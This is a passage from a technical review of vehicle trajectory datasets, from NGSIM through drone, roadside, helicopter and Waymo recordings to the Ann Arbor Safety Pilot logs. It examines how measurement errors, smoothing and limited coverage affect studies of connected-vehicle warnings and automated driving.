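Goodall and colleagues tested this on the Interstate 80 recordings from 5:00 to 5:30. They labelled a random share of the vehicles as connected, hid the others, and compared the algorithm's guesses with the positions of the hidden vehicles. Their score, the effective penetration rate, is

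(connected vehicles + correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all vehicles

With 10 percent of vehicles connected, the score was 30.5 percent when a guess within 9 metres counted as correct. The score adds correct guesses to the number of connected vehicles and subtracts wrong guesses, so out of 100 vehicles, 10 were connected and correct guesses outnumbered wrong ones by about 20. The paper's abstract describes this as locating 30 percent of vehicles, which is not quite accurate. When a guess had to be within 3 metres, the score fell to 4.9 percent, below the 10 percent that making no guesses would have scored. The method also worked only in or just downstream of congestion, because an unconnected car on an open road does not slow other vehicles.

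Nine metres is about two car lengths, which is too coarse for a collision warning. Goodall and colleagues intended the guesses for a ramp meter, a signal that releases cars from a slip road when a gap approaches on the motorway. They had to use a simulated motorway to test whether the guesses improved ramp metering, because filmed cars cannot respond to a new signal. With a quarter of the simulated vehicles connected, the average delay fell from 94.4 to 86.9 seconds, although with ten runs the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.085).

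Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow While Guaranteeing A Safe Distance?*, took up an objection to cautious automated cars, which is that their long following gaps would invite other drivers to cut in. They defined the safe distance as the gap that lets a follower stop in time if the leader suddenly brakes as hard as possible. If both vehicles can brake at the same rate a, and the follower reacts after δ seconds, this is

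safe distance = (v² − v_lead²) / 2a + vδ

This is the condition behind Krauß's safe speed, solved for the gap instead of the speed. Althoff and Lösch set a at 8 m/s² for a dry road. They gave human drivers a reaction time of 2 seconds, which allows for braking too gently at first, and automated vehicles 0.3 seconds. For two cars both travelling at 15 m/s, the safe distance is 30 metres for a human driver and 4.5 metres for an automated car.

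They applied the formula to the US-101 and Lankershim Boulevard recordings, leaving every vehicle on its recorded path and changing only the reaction time.

| Share of gaps that are unsafe | Human driver | Automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| US-101, following in lane | 61.02% | 1.09% |
| US-101, just after another vehicle cuts in | 78.60% | 14.12% |
| Lankershim, following in lane | 51.63% | 3.26% |
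| Lankershim, just after another vehicle cuts in | 48.29% | 10.62% |

An automated car could therefore keep the gaps that people keep now and nearly always be safe, at least until someone cut in. The two columns do not cover the same moments, because Althoff and Lösch counted only gaps of up to five times the safe distance, which at 15 m/s is 150 metres for the human driver but only 22.5 metres for the automated car. Using the human driver's range for both would make the automated car's percentages even lower.

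The assumption that both vehicles can brake equally hard matters more. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car can brake at only 6 m/s², the safe distance at 15 m/s rises from 4.5 to 9.2 metres. The study also assumed that the automated car detects every vehicle around it without extra delay.

Among these studies, only *Safety Assessment of Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses radio messages to control a vehicle's speed directly. If the car directly ahead has no radio, cooperative adaptive cruise control normally reverts to ordinary adaptive cruise control. Park and colleagues evaluated a controller that instead uses messages from a connected car two places ahead, while its own sensors measure the gap to the unconnected car in between. They took three sets of three consecutive vehicles from NGSIM, kept the front two in each set on their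 recorded paths, and let each controller drive the third with a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds.

In the plotted example, the car with ordinary adaptive cruise control overshot the speed of the car ahead five times, and the car with the cooperative controller never did. The cooperative controller's gap stayed within 1.6 metres of the desired one. For ordinary cruise control, the paper reports deviations of up to 3 metres in one passage and often larger ones in another.

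Park and colleagues concluded that the cooperative controller is much safer, but their evidence, from nine recorded vehicles, shows only that it follows more smoothly. Time to collision never fell to a worrying level with either controller, so they relied on deviations from the desired gap. A car that follows three metres too far back deviates from that gap without being in danger. The paper also describes the three sets as "carefully selected" in its methods and "randomly selected" in its conclusions. With so few sets, the method of selection could affect the result.

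### What the recordings add and what they lack

All three studies needed the gaps that real drivers leave, which a modeller would otherwise have had to assume. The recordings also contain lane changes that few modellers would have written rules for. On US-101, 29 percent of the gaps that drivers cut into were already too short by the human standard. Because the cameras filmed nearly every vehicle, a researcher can choose afterwards which ones to treat as having radios and still check what the others were doing, as Goodall and colleagues had to do to score their guesses.

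The recordings contain almost no dangerous events, however. The vehicles on the two motorways and Lankershim Boulevard covered at most about 5,000 miles, assuming each drove the full length of the road in view. Over that distance, the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, gives an expected 0.01 crashes or so. The rate from the naturalistic driving study mentioned earlier, 214 near-crashes per million miles, gives about one near-crash. A researcher evaluating a collision warning on these data therefore has to rely on mild conflicts or add dangerous events.

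The choice of sites also limits what the data can be used to evaluate. Most of the recorded traffic is congested, so the data provide little evidence about warnings at high speed. Intersection movement assist is most useful at junctions without signals where a driver cannot see the crossing traffic, but seven of the eight filmed junctions have signals. NGSIM records how vehicles encounter each other on only four short stretches of road, so it cannot be used to estimate how often each kind of encounter occurs across a city.

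The recordings contain no radio data, so they cannot show which messages a truck or a building would have blocked. Goodall and colleagues allowed for lost messages by using one report per second instead of ten. Park and colleagues do not describe any message loss.

The filmed area is also too short for a radio test. NHTSA's proposed minimum range was 300 metres in every direction. The Interstate 80 site is 500 metres long, so even a car exactly in the middle has only 250 metres of filmed road ahead and behind. The data therefore never include all the vehicles whose signals a car could receive. On the 640-metre US-101 site, only cars in the middle 40 metres have 300 metres of filmed road both ahead and behind. The motorway recordings also leave out the opposite carriageway, where connected vehicles would be transmitting on the same channel.

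### How a small position error becomes a large acceleration error

A camera records positions. Software has to calculate speed from changes in position and acceleration from changes in speed, and both steps magnify errors. Suppose that each recorded position is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ, independently of the others, and that the samples are Δt seconds apart. For three successive positions x₁, x₂ and x₃:

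speed = (x₂ − x₁) / Δt, with error √2 × σ / Δt

acceleration = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt², with error √6 × σ / Δt²

The √2 appears because the squares of two independent errors add up. The √6 appears because the middle position counts twice, and 1² + 2² + 1² = 6. An error of 0.1 metres at ten samples a second then gives

speed error = 1.41 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.4 m/s

acceleration error = 2.45 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 24.5 m/s²

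The typical acceleration error is three times the hardest braking that Althoff and Lösch allow a car on a dry road. The figure of 0.1 metres is also optimistic for Interstate 80, where, according to Coifman and Li's 2024 paper, one pixel of the original video covered about 15 centimetres of road near the building and up to about 60 centimetres at the far ends.

Speed errors also distort time to collision. Two cars in a queue, 6 metres apart and travelling at the same speed, have an infinite true time to collision. An error of 1.4 m/s in each car's speed produces an error of 2 m/s in their closing speed. A measured closing speed of 4 m/s or more gives a time to collision of 1.5 seconds or less. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens in about 2.3 percent of samples, which at ten samples a second means a false conflict roughly every four seconds.

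Comparing positions one second apart would cut the errors to 0.14 m/s and 0.24 m/s². But a driver can brake hard and release the pedal within a second or two, so this would also blur the events that safety researchers look for.

In real video, the errors in successive frames tend to be similar, so they partly cancel in the subtraction and the recorded accelerations are less extreme than the formula implies. However, such errors do not average out over a second or two, so smoothing does not remove them.

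### The first audits and the reconstruction

In *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008) warned that speeds and accelerations calculated directly from the NGSIM positions were unusable, and proposed first smoothing every trajectory with a moving average.

*On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (Punzo, Borzacchiello and Ciuffo, 2011) then audited all the NGSIM datasets. It checked for abrupt changes in acceleration that no car could produce, oscillations too fast to come from driving, and inconsistencies within each trajectory and between neighbouring vehicles. According to the summary in *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (Punzo, 2014), between 4.0 and 12.4 percent of leader–follower pairs had physically impossible spacing, depending on the dataset.

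Punzo's 2014 presentation also gives figures for one of the Interstate 80 datasets:

- 13 percent of the recorded accelerations were above 3 m/s², and 7 percent were below −5 m/s².
- 4 percent of vehicles appeared to exceed 110 km/h at some point, on a heavily congested road.
- 7 percent of vehicles at some point had a negative gap, which means that they overlapped the vehicle ahead.

Punzo counted 19 journal studies since 2012 that used NGSIM trajectories, and only five had filtered the data to reduce measurement errors.

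Ordinary filters do not remove these tracking errors either. Suppose the tracking software falls behind a car and then jumps 2 metres forward to catch up. In the raw data, the car's speed is 20 m/s too high for a tenth of a second. After averaging over one second, it is 2 m/s too high for a whole second, so the error looks like normal driving. Montanino and Punzo (2013) objected more generally, in *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, that smoothing spreads out the effects of an error without treating its cause.

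Their alternative first finds the stretches where the acceleration is physically impossible. It discards and rebuilds those stretches, then filters out the remaining noise. It rebuilds each stretch using information from the remaining data, such as the distance the car covered during that stretch, and the physical limits of a car's motion.

Montanino and Punzo (2015), in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns*, added the requirement that followers stay behind their leaders. This is difficult because correcting one car's path changes the gap to the next, and a car that changes lanes can be ahead of another car at one time and behind it at another. In one case, Punzo found 53 vehicles whose corrections all depended on one another.

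### Back to the video

Montanino and Punzo worked with the published trajectories. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, argued that cleaning or interpolating those trajectories could not correct the errors. Their evidence came from the original video, which shows where the vehicles were.

Comparing a trajectory with video by eye is slow, and an error of a metre is hard to spot in a path hundreds of metres long. Coifman and Li (2022) present a quicker way in *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories*. They take the line of pixels along the middle of a lane from every frame and place these lines side by side. Time then runs from left to right, distance runs upwards, and each vehicle appears as a sloping stripe. Next, they shift each line of pixels by the distance a vehicle had travelled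 according to the NGSIM data. If the data are right, that vehicle's stripe becomes flat, and any remaining wobble is an error.

Within a stretch of 80 metres, one truck's reported position ranged from 1.2 metres to one side of its true position to 7.3 metres to the other. Tests of whether the data are physically possible can miss such an error, because a reported position that drifts gradually from the true one may never imply an implausible speed or acceleration.

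Part of the error comes from projecting a slanted view onto flat ground. The roof of a truck is well above the road, so the projection places it farther from the camera than it really is. This error grows as the truck moves away from the camera. Cameras that look straight down, such as those on drones, largely avoid it.

Coifman and Li also found two faults in the way the Interstate 80 camera views fitted together. In their 2022 paper, they showed that the cropped views overlapped, and in their 2024 paper they measured overlaps of 3.5 to 12 feet (1.1 to 3.7 metres) at the six boundaries, adding up to roughly 40 feet in each lane. Those stretches of road are therefore counted twice in the NGSIM data, so every vehicle seems to speed up as it passes from one camera to the next. In the 2024 paper, they also found that the cameras' scales ranged from 3 percent too small to 5 percent too large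 relative to their neighbours, so a car at a steady 10 m/s could appear to be travelling at 10.5 m/s in the next view.

In data fed to a collision warning, the overlaps create approaches that never took place. If two cars travel 6 metres apart at the same steady speed and cross a boundary where the views overlap by 7 feet (2.1 metres), the recorded gap grows to 8.1 metres when the leader crosses and shrinks back to 6 metres when the follower does. If smoothing spreads the decrease over one second, the follower appears to close in at 2.1 m/s, and the time to collision drops from infinity to less than four seconds.

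To correct the faults, Coifman and Li traced the vehicles again by hand, separately in each lane and camera. They also realigned the cameras by matching lane markings in the video to those in a 2007 Google Earth image. The aerial photograph supplied with the NGSIM data was unsuitable because a shadow covered part of the road and the painted lane lines were not visible. After the realignment, nearly all the road markings in the video were within a foot of their position in the Google Earth image, and the false peaks in speed and acceleration at the camera boundaries disappeared.

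The new trajectories are 14 percent longer and include 23 percent more vehicles, adding 472 to the original 2,034. The added vehicles were already on the filmed stretch when recording started or still on it when recording ended, and the NGSIM researchers had left such vehicles out. In the original data, the road therefore seems to start empty and fill up. At the average speed of 15 mph, a vehicle needs more than a minute to cross the stretch, so a V2V test that begins with the first frame omits many of the vehicles that were on the road.

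The re-extraction covers only the first of the three Interstate 80 periods, and Coifman and Li measured only positions along the road. They kept the original NGSIM values for sideways position, and therefore for the timing of lane changes. For the vehicles they added, the data include the lane but not the sideways position within it.

### Can filtering repair the data?

Both teams agree that the raw data are unfit for studying individual speeds and accelerations, but they disagree about whether the published trajectories contain enough information to repair them. Montanino and Punzo's method can detect an error only if it breaks a physical rule. An acceleration of 30 m/s² breaks one, but the slow drift of a truck may not, and an overlap between cameras does not once smoothing has turned it into a mild burst of speed. The reconstruction may even preserve the overlaps, because it treats the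 recorded distance across a damaged stretch as correct.

Montanino and Punzo acknowledge that they cannot directly check whether their reconstructed trajectories are closer to the true ones, which are unknown, so they used an indirect test. They fitted a car-following model and a lane-changing model to every driver, first with the raw trajectories and then with the reconstructed ones, and simulated Interstate 80 with each set of fitted models. The simulation based on the reconstructed trajectories reproduced the recorded congestion better. In their 2015 paper, they present this as a clear improvement, but Punzo had called it slight the year before. Both simulations produced too little congestion at the start of the stretch and too much at the end.

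This is some evidence that the reconstruction helps, but it cannot show that any particular car's reconstructed position is correct. Coifman and Li have the stronger case when it comes to counting close calls, where a metre can decide whether an event counts, because they checked the trajectories against the video. The two teams seem to have worked on the same 15 minutes of Interstate 80, so comparing the reconstructed trajectories with the hand-traced ones could show how much of the error a filter can remove.

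### Which uses survive the errors

The errors affect averages over many vehicles least. When Punzo averaged speeds over cells of 10 metres and 10 seconds, the raw and reconstructed data looked almost identical. The connected-vehicle study *Highway traffic state estimation using speed measurements* (2015) needs only such averages. It treats a random share of the Interstate 80 vehicles as connected and estimates traffic density from their average speed on each segment. But averaging does not remove errors that affect every vehicle at the same place, such as the false peaks at the camera boundaries, which Coifman and Li found by plotting the median speed at each foot of road.

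Noise in the recordings also seems to have little effect on fitting a car-following model. Montanino and Punzo got nearly the same parameters from raw and reconstructed trajectories, although they first had to work around the negative gaps. Punzo explains that the model acts as a filter, because a simulated follower responds smoothly even when the leader's recorded speed jumps about. Ossen and Hoogendoorn had earlier found a large effect, but they had added independent, normally distributed errors to artificial data, and the differences between the raw and reconstructed positions are neither independent nor normally distributed. Montanino and Punzo's comparison covers only the errors that their reconstruction removes, so it cannot show whether the overlaps and scale errors matter if both versions contain them.

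Lane-changing models are more sensitive to errors in the data. Their fitted parameters changed noticeably after the reconstruction, and the hand-traced data do not help, because they keep the original lane-change times. Counts of hard braking and short times to collision are the least reliable use of the original data. Xyntarakis and colleagues still found an excess of dangerous moments after averaging the positions over one second.

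Errors in the NGSIM data do not affect the three V2V and automation studies equally. Goodall and colleagues treated the data as ground truth. Most position errors fall within their 9-metre tolerance, but their algorithm adds a hidden car when an acceleration is 1.96 m/s² lower than expected, and errors of that size are common in the raw data. They describe no smoothing, so noise probably caused the algorithm to add some of these cars.

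An error of a metre hardly matters when the safe distance is 30 metres, so Althoff and Lösch's finding that most people follow too closely is secure. The same error matters more when the safe distance is 4.5 metres. Nearly all the recorded gaps were longer than that, so random errors would push more safe gaps below the limit than unsafe gaps above it. The figures of 1 and 3 percent are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

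Park and colleagues smoothed their data and gave both controllers the same recorded cars to follow, which makes the comparison fairer. But smoothing cannot remove a false burst of speed at a camera boundary, and the number of speed overshoots is sensitive to how a controller reacts to such bursts. Park and colleagues do not say which NGSIM sites the vehicles came from.

Researchers who want to repeat these tests on better trajectories can use about 15 minutes of hand-traced traffic. The US Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Open Data* (2022) still offers the raw video, so they could trace the remaining two and a quarter hours in the same way.

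## Later recordings from drones, roadside cameras and automated vehicles

A single drone camera pointing straight down avoids the slanted, badly joined views that caused many of NGSIM's position errors. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University began filming German traffic this way in 2017, and other groups have since filmed from tall poles and helicopters or used the sensors on automated cars. Their datasets are larger than NGSIM, but each method has drawbacks for a safety study.

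### Drones over motorways and junctions

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes 16.5 hours of motorway traffic from six sites around Cologne, with about 110,000 vehicles. A drone filmed both carriageways at 25 frames per second, and a neural network identified the pixels belonging to vehicles. On average, the detected vehicle midpoints were within 3 cm of hand-made labels, both along and across the road. Because the labels came from the same images, this check does not cover errors in stabilising the video or converting pixels to metres. RWTH Aachen's *highD Dataset* page states the error more cautiously, as typically under 10 cm.

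The drone films only about 420 metres of road, so a vehicle stays in view for a median of 13.6 seconds. Even a car in the middle has 210 metres of filmed road in each direction, less than the 300-metre radio range that NHTSA proposed. The recordings average 17 minutes, and the team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm.

Most of the traffic in highD moves fast, which complements the congested traffic in NGSIM, but *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that this makes highD less suitable for testing automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h. The vehicles covered 45,000 km, or about 28,000 miles. At the rates used earlier for NGSIM, vehicles driving that distance would have about 0.05 reported crashes and six near-crashes.

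The same university filmed four junctions in Aachen for a dataset called inD. None has traffic signals, so inD suits tests of intersection movement assist better than NGSIM does. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) reports 10 hours of recordings and more than 11,500 road users, including over 5,000 pedestrians and cyclists. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) gives a later count of 13,599 road users.

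The filmed areas range from 80 by 40 metres to 140 by 70 metres. A car travelling along the longer side at the speed limit of 50 km/h reaches the centre of the largest area in about five seconds and the centre of the smallest in less than three. A warning system might need to act before the car enters the filmed area.

### What happens outside the picture

With such a short view, researchers also cannot see why drivers act as they do. Drivers make discretionary lane changes to get better conditions, such as a higher speed, and mandatory ones to reach an exit or avoid an obstruction. The highD recordings include no ramps, so researchers have mainly used them to study discretionary lane changes.

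Wang and Gao (2025), in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, checked this assumption at the site that supplied 37 of the 60 recordings. For each of 10,127 lane changes, they subtracted the average speed in the second before the change from the average speed in the second after it. They then repeated the calculation with the average over the five seconds after the change.

On average, vehicles crossing the picture from left to right gained 0.23 m/s on the one-second measure and 0.50 m/s on the five-second measure. Vehicles going from right to left lost an average of 0.12 m/s and 0.39 m/s. All four averages differed significantly from zero, and the two directions differed significantly from each other.

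Wang and Gao suspect that there are ramps just outside the picture, and that left-to-right traffic has recently passed an entrance while right-to-left traffic is approaching an exit. To test this, they excluded the right-to-left vehicles that moved towards the slow lane, since some of those drivers may have been heading for the exit. The average speed changes of the rest were 0.04 and −0.01 m/s, no longer significantly below zero. Lane changes also became more frequent towards the supposed ramps.

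Dropping moves towards the slow lane might raise the average even without an exit, because drivers who move back after overtaking have less reason to speed up. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because Wang and Gao's figures imply that moves towards the slow lane gained about 0.12 m/s in left-to-right traffic and lost about 0.24 m/s in right-to-left traffic. Something else must differ between the two directions, but it need not be a ramp. Wang and Gao did not compare the lane changers with vehicles that stayed in lane, so their figures do not rule out a slope or a queue further on that slowed everyone. The exact locations of the sites are undisclosed, so nobody can use a map to settle the question.

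A driver about to miss an exit may cut into a gap that a driver who only wants to go faster would refuse. Researchers testing a lane-change warning therefore need to know which kind of driver is in their data, and centimetre accuracy does not help them tell the two apart. Wang and Gao found similar inconsistencies at the other sites. They advise researchers to filter the data first, for example by using only left-to-right traffic to study discretionary lane changes.

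### Four miles of cameras in Tennessee

Filming a longer stretch of road requires more cameras. I-24 MOTION is a permanent installation near Nashville with 276 cameras on 40 poles, each 110 to 135 feet tall. It covers 4.2 miles (6.75 km) of Interstate 24 in both directions. Over roughly nine-tenths of this stretch, a car has at least 300 metres of filmed road both ahead and behind. In *I-24 MOTION*, Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues (2023) released 47 hours of data from ten days in late 2022, with about 600,000 vehicles.

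The recordings also include at least three crashes, among them a severe rear-end collision and a sideswipe during a lane change. If every vehicle drove the full stretch, the total would be about 2.5 million miles. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, about five reported crashes would be expected over that distance, which is too few to measure whether a warning reduces crashes.

Nine computers each track vehicles through their own set of cameras, so a car that drives the full length of the monitored road is first recorded as at least nine fragments. Overpasses and large trucks cause further breaks, as does the loss of one camera pole, which a car knocked out the week before most of the recordings. *Automatic vehicle trajectory data reconstruction at scale*, by Wang, Gloudemans and colleagues, describes software that joins the fragments. The software scores each possible link by how plausibly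 a single vehicle could have produced both fragments, then chooses the set of links with the best total score. In tests, it combined 60 to 77 percent of the fragments and made the trajectories 3 to 4.5 times longer.

The remaining breaks in the trajectories would distort a test of V2V communication. If a researcher assigns radios to a random tenth of the trajectories, a car whose trajectory is split in two can gain or lose its radio partway along the road.

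Positions are also less accurate than in highD. Gloudemans and colleagues compared their software's output with over 600,000 hand-labelled positions from 18 cameras. Of the positions they could match, 84 percent were within 3 feet (0.9 metres) and 36 percent within 1 foot. They considered the first release suitable for studying traffic waves and other large-scale patterns, and left ensuring plausible gaps between vehicles to later processing. For privacy and storage reasons, they generally do not keep the video. Outside the hand-labelled samples, researchers therefore cannot check the trajectories as Coifman and Li did for Interstate 80.

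*Noise-Aware Generative Microscopic Traffic Simulation* (2025) repackaged 40 hours of the westbound traffic as clips of up to 9 seconds and 32 vehicles, a format that suits existing software for simulating traffic around automated cars. A car at 30 m/s covers only 270 metres in 9 seconds, so the default clips lose the main advantage of recording a four-mile road. The release includes code for making longer clips.

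### Filming automated cars from outside

None of these datasets identifies automated vehicles. The US Third Generation Simulation project, a successor to NGSIM, put automated vehicles into ordinary traffic and filmed how people drove around them. *Introduction to the Third Generation Simulation Dataset* (Ammourah, Beigi and colleagues, 2024) lists six two-hour recordings from Chicago and Washington, D.C. The US Department of Transportation released the Washington data in January 2025.

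A helicopter hovered over a motorway in Chicago for one recording and followed the test cars for three others, which gave much longer trajectories. On Interstate 294, for example, it followed three cars using adaptive cruise control for three miles, and the cars showed signs of string stability. Flying over Washington was difficult, so the researchers used fixed cameras there, on overpasses along Interstate 395 and on buildings around a city block.

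Ammourah and colleagues call the test cars connected and automated, but the recordings contain no V2V messages. They list only two test cars on Interstate 395 and one around the city block. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 21 automated vehicles on the interstate, and *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) counts 28 identification numbers for automated vehicles around the block, so these must be mostly repeated passes by the same cars. The data can show the reactions of many people to those cars, but not how automated cars in general behave.

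The fixed cameras also left gaps. Ammourah and colleagues matched vehicles by hand from one section of Interstate 395 to the next and filled the missing stretches by linear interpolation. This assumes a constant speed, so the data would not show a driver braking and recovering within a gap. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) reports that the city block data do not record the signal phases, so a researcher has to infer from the traffic who had a green light.

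### Recording from the automated car

An automated car already carries cameras, radar or laser scanners, so it can record wherever it drives. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded by the vehicles of the driverless taxi company Waymo. The dataset contains 574 hours of traffic on 1,750 km of road in six US cities, divided into about 103,000 clips of 20 seconds each.

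The Waymo clips have by far the widest coverage of any dataset discussed here, but they do not show how often different encounters happen. Waymo selected them by searching a much larger archive for merges, turns across traffic, close passes and other interactions, so the mix of encounters reflects the search criteria.

The sensors also record only what they can detect from the car. This is a particular problem for testing intersection movement assist, because a car hidden behind a building enters the recording only once the Waymo car's sensors detect it, when a warning is much less useful. A drone overhead would have filmed both cars throughout, provided they stayed within its small field of view.

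| Recording | Road in view | Duration | Vehicles | Samples per second | Automated vehicles | Radio data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 2.3 km over four sites | 2.5 hours | over 14,000 | 10 | none | none |
| highD | about 420 m at each of six sites | 16.5 hours | about 110,000 | 25 | none identified | none |
| inD | up to 140 m at each of four junctions | 10 hours | 13,599 road users, including pedestrians and cyclists | 25 | none identified | none |
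| I-24 MOTION, first release | 6.75 km | 47 hours | about 600,000 | 25 | none identified | none |
| Third Generation Simulation | 0.55 to 4.8 km on motorways, plus one city block | 12 hours | 400 to 500 per run on Interstate 294 | 10 at the city block | one to three test cars per recording | none |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1,750 km | 574 hours | 7.64 million tracks, including pedestrians and cyclists | 10 | at least one in every clip | none |

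### Checking Waymo's data from a helicopter

Researchers often treat the Waymo trajectories as exact, although Waymo publishes no estimate of their error. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the trajectories with independent helicopter footage. The helicopter followed driverless taxis around Phoenix, Arizona, in January 2023 and filmed them and the human drivers nearby.

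To measure the error in their data, Zhang and colleagues marked 40 points along a 2.2 km road and found the video frame in which each vehicle passed each point. They then compared the true distance between pairs of points with the distance in the extracted trajectory. Across 60 comparisons, the error along the road averaged 0.28 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.08 metres. They assumed that the errors for any two vehicles were independent, so the standard deviation of the error in the gap between them is √2 × 1.08, or about 1.5 metres.

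They corrected for this error with a method called simulation–extrapolation. It involves adding more noise to the data, observing how the result changes, and extending that trend back to zero noise. The result here was a distance between two driving episodes, based on gap, speed and relative speed. The calculation stretches time so that the same manoeuvre performed slightly later still counts as similar. If T(0) is the distance in the original data, and T(1) and T(2) are the distances after adding one and two times the original error variance, a quadratic curve through the three values gives

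corrected distance = 3T(0) − 3T(1) + T(2)

For example, if the values were 1.00, 1.15 and 1.28, the corrected distance would be 0.83. Zhang and colleagues then asked whether Phoenix episodes were further from Waymo episodes than Waymo episodes were from each other.

They examined three driving situations. The first was a queue setting off at a green light. They timed the headway, which is the interval between one vehicle and the next passing the same point. They read the Phoenix headways directly from the video, so these needed no correction. Driverless taxis behind human drivers had headways of about 2 seconds, shorter than any in the Waymo data, but there were only seven of them. Headways did not differ significantly for humans behind humans or humans behind taxis.

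Another comparison did suggest a problem with the human headways in the Waymo data. On average, they were longer at every position in the queue than those Lin and Thomas measured at three American intersections in 2005. The second vehicle's headway averaged 2.89 seconds in the Waymo data and 2.31 seconds in the earlier study.

Zhang and colleagues compared 38 Phoenix episodes of vehicles braking to a stop behind another vehicle with 775 from Waymo, and 13 Phoenix lane changes by automated cars with 200 from Waymo. Measured by the distances between episodes, the Phoenix episodes differed significantly from the Waymo ones in both cases (p < 0.0001 for stopping and p = 0.0086 for lane changes). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the test shuffled the distances as if they were independent, even though each Phoenix stop contributes to 775 of them.

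Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Waymo data under-represent short headways and abrupt braking. Their evidence on headways is more direct. For braking, they used a distance measure, which shows that two sets of stops differ but not which set contains the harder braking.

They were also cautious about the cause of the differences. The Waymo clips date from before 2021 and come from several cities, while the Phoenix footage shows one area in 2023, after substantial changes to the taxis' software. The roads, traffic and measuring methods also differed. At the traffic lights, the only significant difference from Phoenix involved the taxis, and newer software could explain it as well as smoothing could. The long human headways are harder to attribute to software, but they come from different intersections and years. To separate the causes, researchers would need to film Waymo cars from above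 while the cars make their own recordings. Zhang and colleagues call for data releases of this kind.

### How smoothing removes dangerous events

Even very accurate positions need smoothing before anyone can calculate acceleration from them. By the formula used for NGSIM, independent errors of 3 cm at 25 samples a second would produce an acceleration error of

√6 × 0.03 / 0.04² = 46 m/s²

The makers of highD, inD, I-24 MOTION and the Third Generation Simulation data therefore all smooth their trajectories.

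Waymo had another reason to do so, since it released its dataset for motion prediction, in which a model forecasts where each road user will be over the next eight seconds. Several of the standard scores measure how far the predicted positions are from the recorded ones. Random jitter in the recorded positions makes this task harder without giving the model any useful information about driving. To reduce this jitter, Waymo's software estimates each position from sensor data both before and after that moment, which it can do because it processes the recording later.

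Smoothing can hide hard braking, as a simple example with a moving average shows, although Waymo's method is much more complex. Suppose a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second, then releases the pedal. Averaging the positions over a one-second window shifts the car's recorded position by less than 0.3 metres at any moment, which hardly affects a prediction score. But it also halves the peak braking to 4 m/s², too little to count as a near-crash in the Interstate 80 trial.

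In the smoothed data, the car also starts to slow half a second before the real driver brakes, because the average includes later positions. In a test of the emergency electronic brake light, a simulated radio message based on this data could go out too early and make the warning seem more useful than it is.

Some quality checks can hide the problem. Gloudemans and colleagues count an acceleration as feasible if it is below 10 ft/s² (about 3 m/s²), and every acceleration in their two test scenes passed. If the limit also applies to braking, the check would count a real emergency stop as an error.

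*Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* uses Gaussian filters, which give nearby moments more weight and are intended to preserve braking and turning. A narrow filter preserves more of a short event but also more noise, so a safety study needs the unsmoothed positions and an error estimate to choose the width. An acceleration sensor inside the car avoids this trade-off because it measures braking directly. Ammourah and colleagues had such sensors in their test cars near Chicago, but not in the surrounding cars.

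## Recordings made by connected vehicles: the Safety Pilot data

Mo and colleagues searched GPS logs from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, the trial of connected vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for moments when two cars came close. They wanted the network realism that they found lacking in simulators. A GPS receiver records only the car it is in, but it covers the whole trip, whereas a camera above a road records every vehicle, usually for only a few hundred metres. Analysts can search GPS logs for close encounters if enough cars in one town have receivers.

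### Vehicles, drivers and logs

The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute ran the trial for the US Department of Transportation and launched it in August 2012. *Safety Pilot Model Deployment* (Bezzina and Sayer, 2015) lists 2,836 planned installations. Of these, 2,450 were devices that could broadcast safety messages but not receive them. The other 386 could do both and consisted of 300 aftermarket units, 64 cars with a built-in system, and 22 trucks and buses. The aftermarket units gave audible warnings of hard braking ahead, an imminent rear-end collision, or excessive speed in a curve.

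Each device logged the messages it sent, ten times a second. By June 2014, these logs covered nearly 4 million trips and 25 million of the eventual 34 million miles. About 115 vehicles also carried a recorder with four cameras, which stored the warnings that drivers received and had covered 1.7 million miles by the same date. *Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2021) used the trial's forward-collision warnings to check the results of a driving-simulator experiment.

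The logs contain errors. Some devices froze or broadcast a wrong position at the start of a trip. Message times are also 34 seconds off standard time, because the technical standard that defined them contained a wrong constant. An analyst who combines these times with times from another source without correcting the difference will miss real encounters and find false ones, since a car at 15 m/s travels 510 metres in 34 seconds.

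The participants were not a random sample of local drivers. The Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, simulated traffic in the test area to find the recruitment plan that would produce the most meetings between equipped vehicles. The institute then recruited parents at six local schools and employees of the university's hospital and engineering college, starting with those who reported the most driving in the area. For the second group of drivers of the 64 cars with built-in equipment, it picked people already in the trial who drove most in the test area. Three equipped trucks met too few other equipped vehicles on their normal deliveries, so the institute's own staff drove them on set routes twice a day in peak traffic, which is not naturalistic driving.

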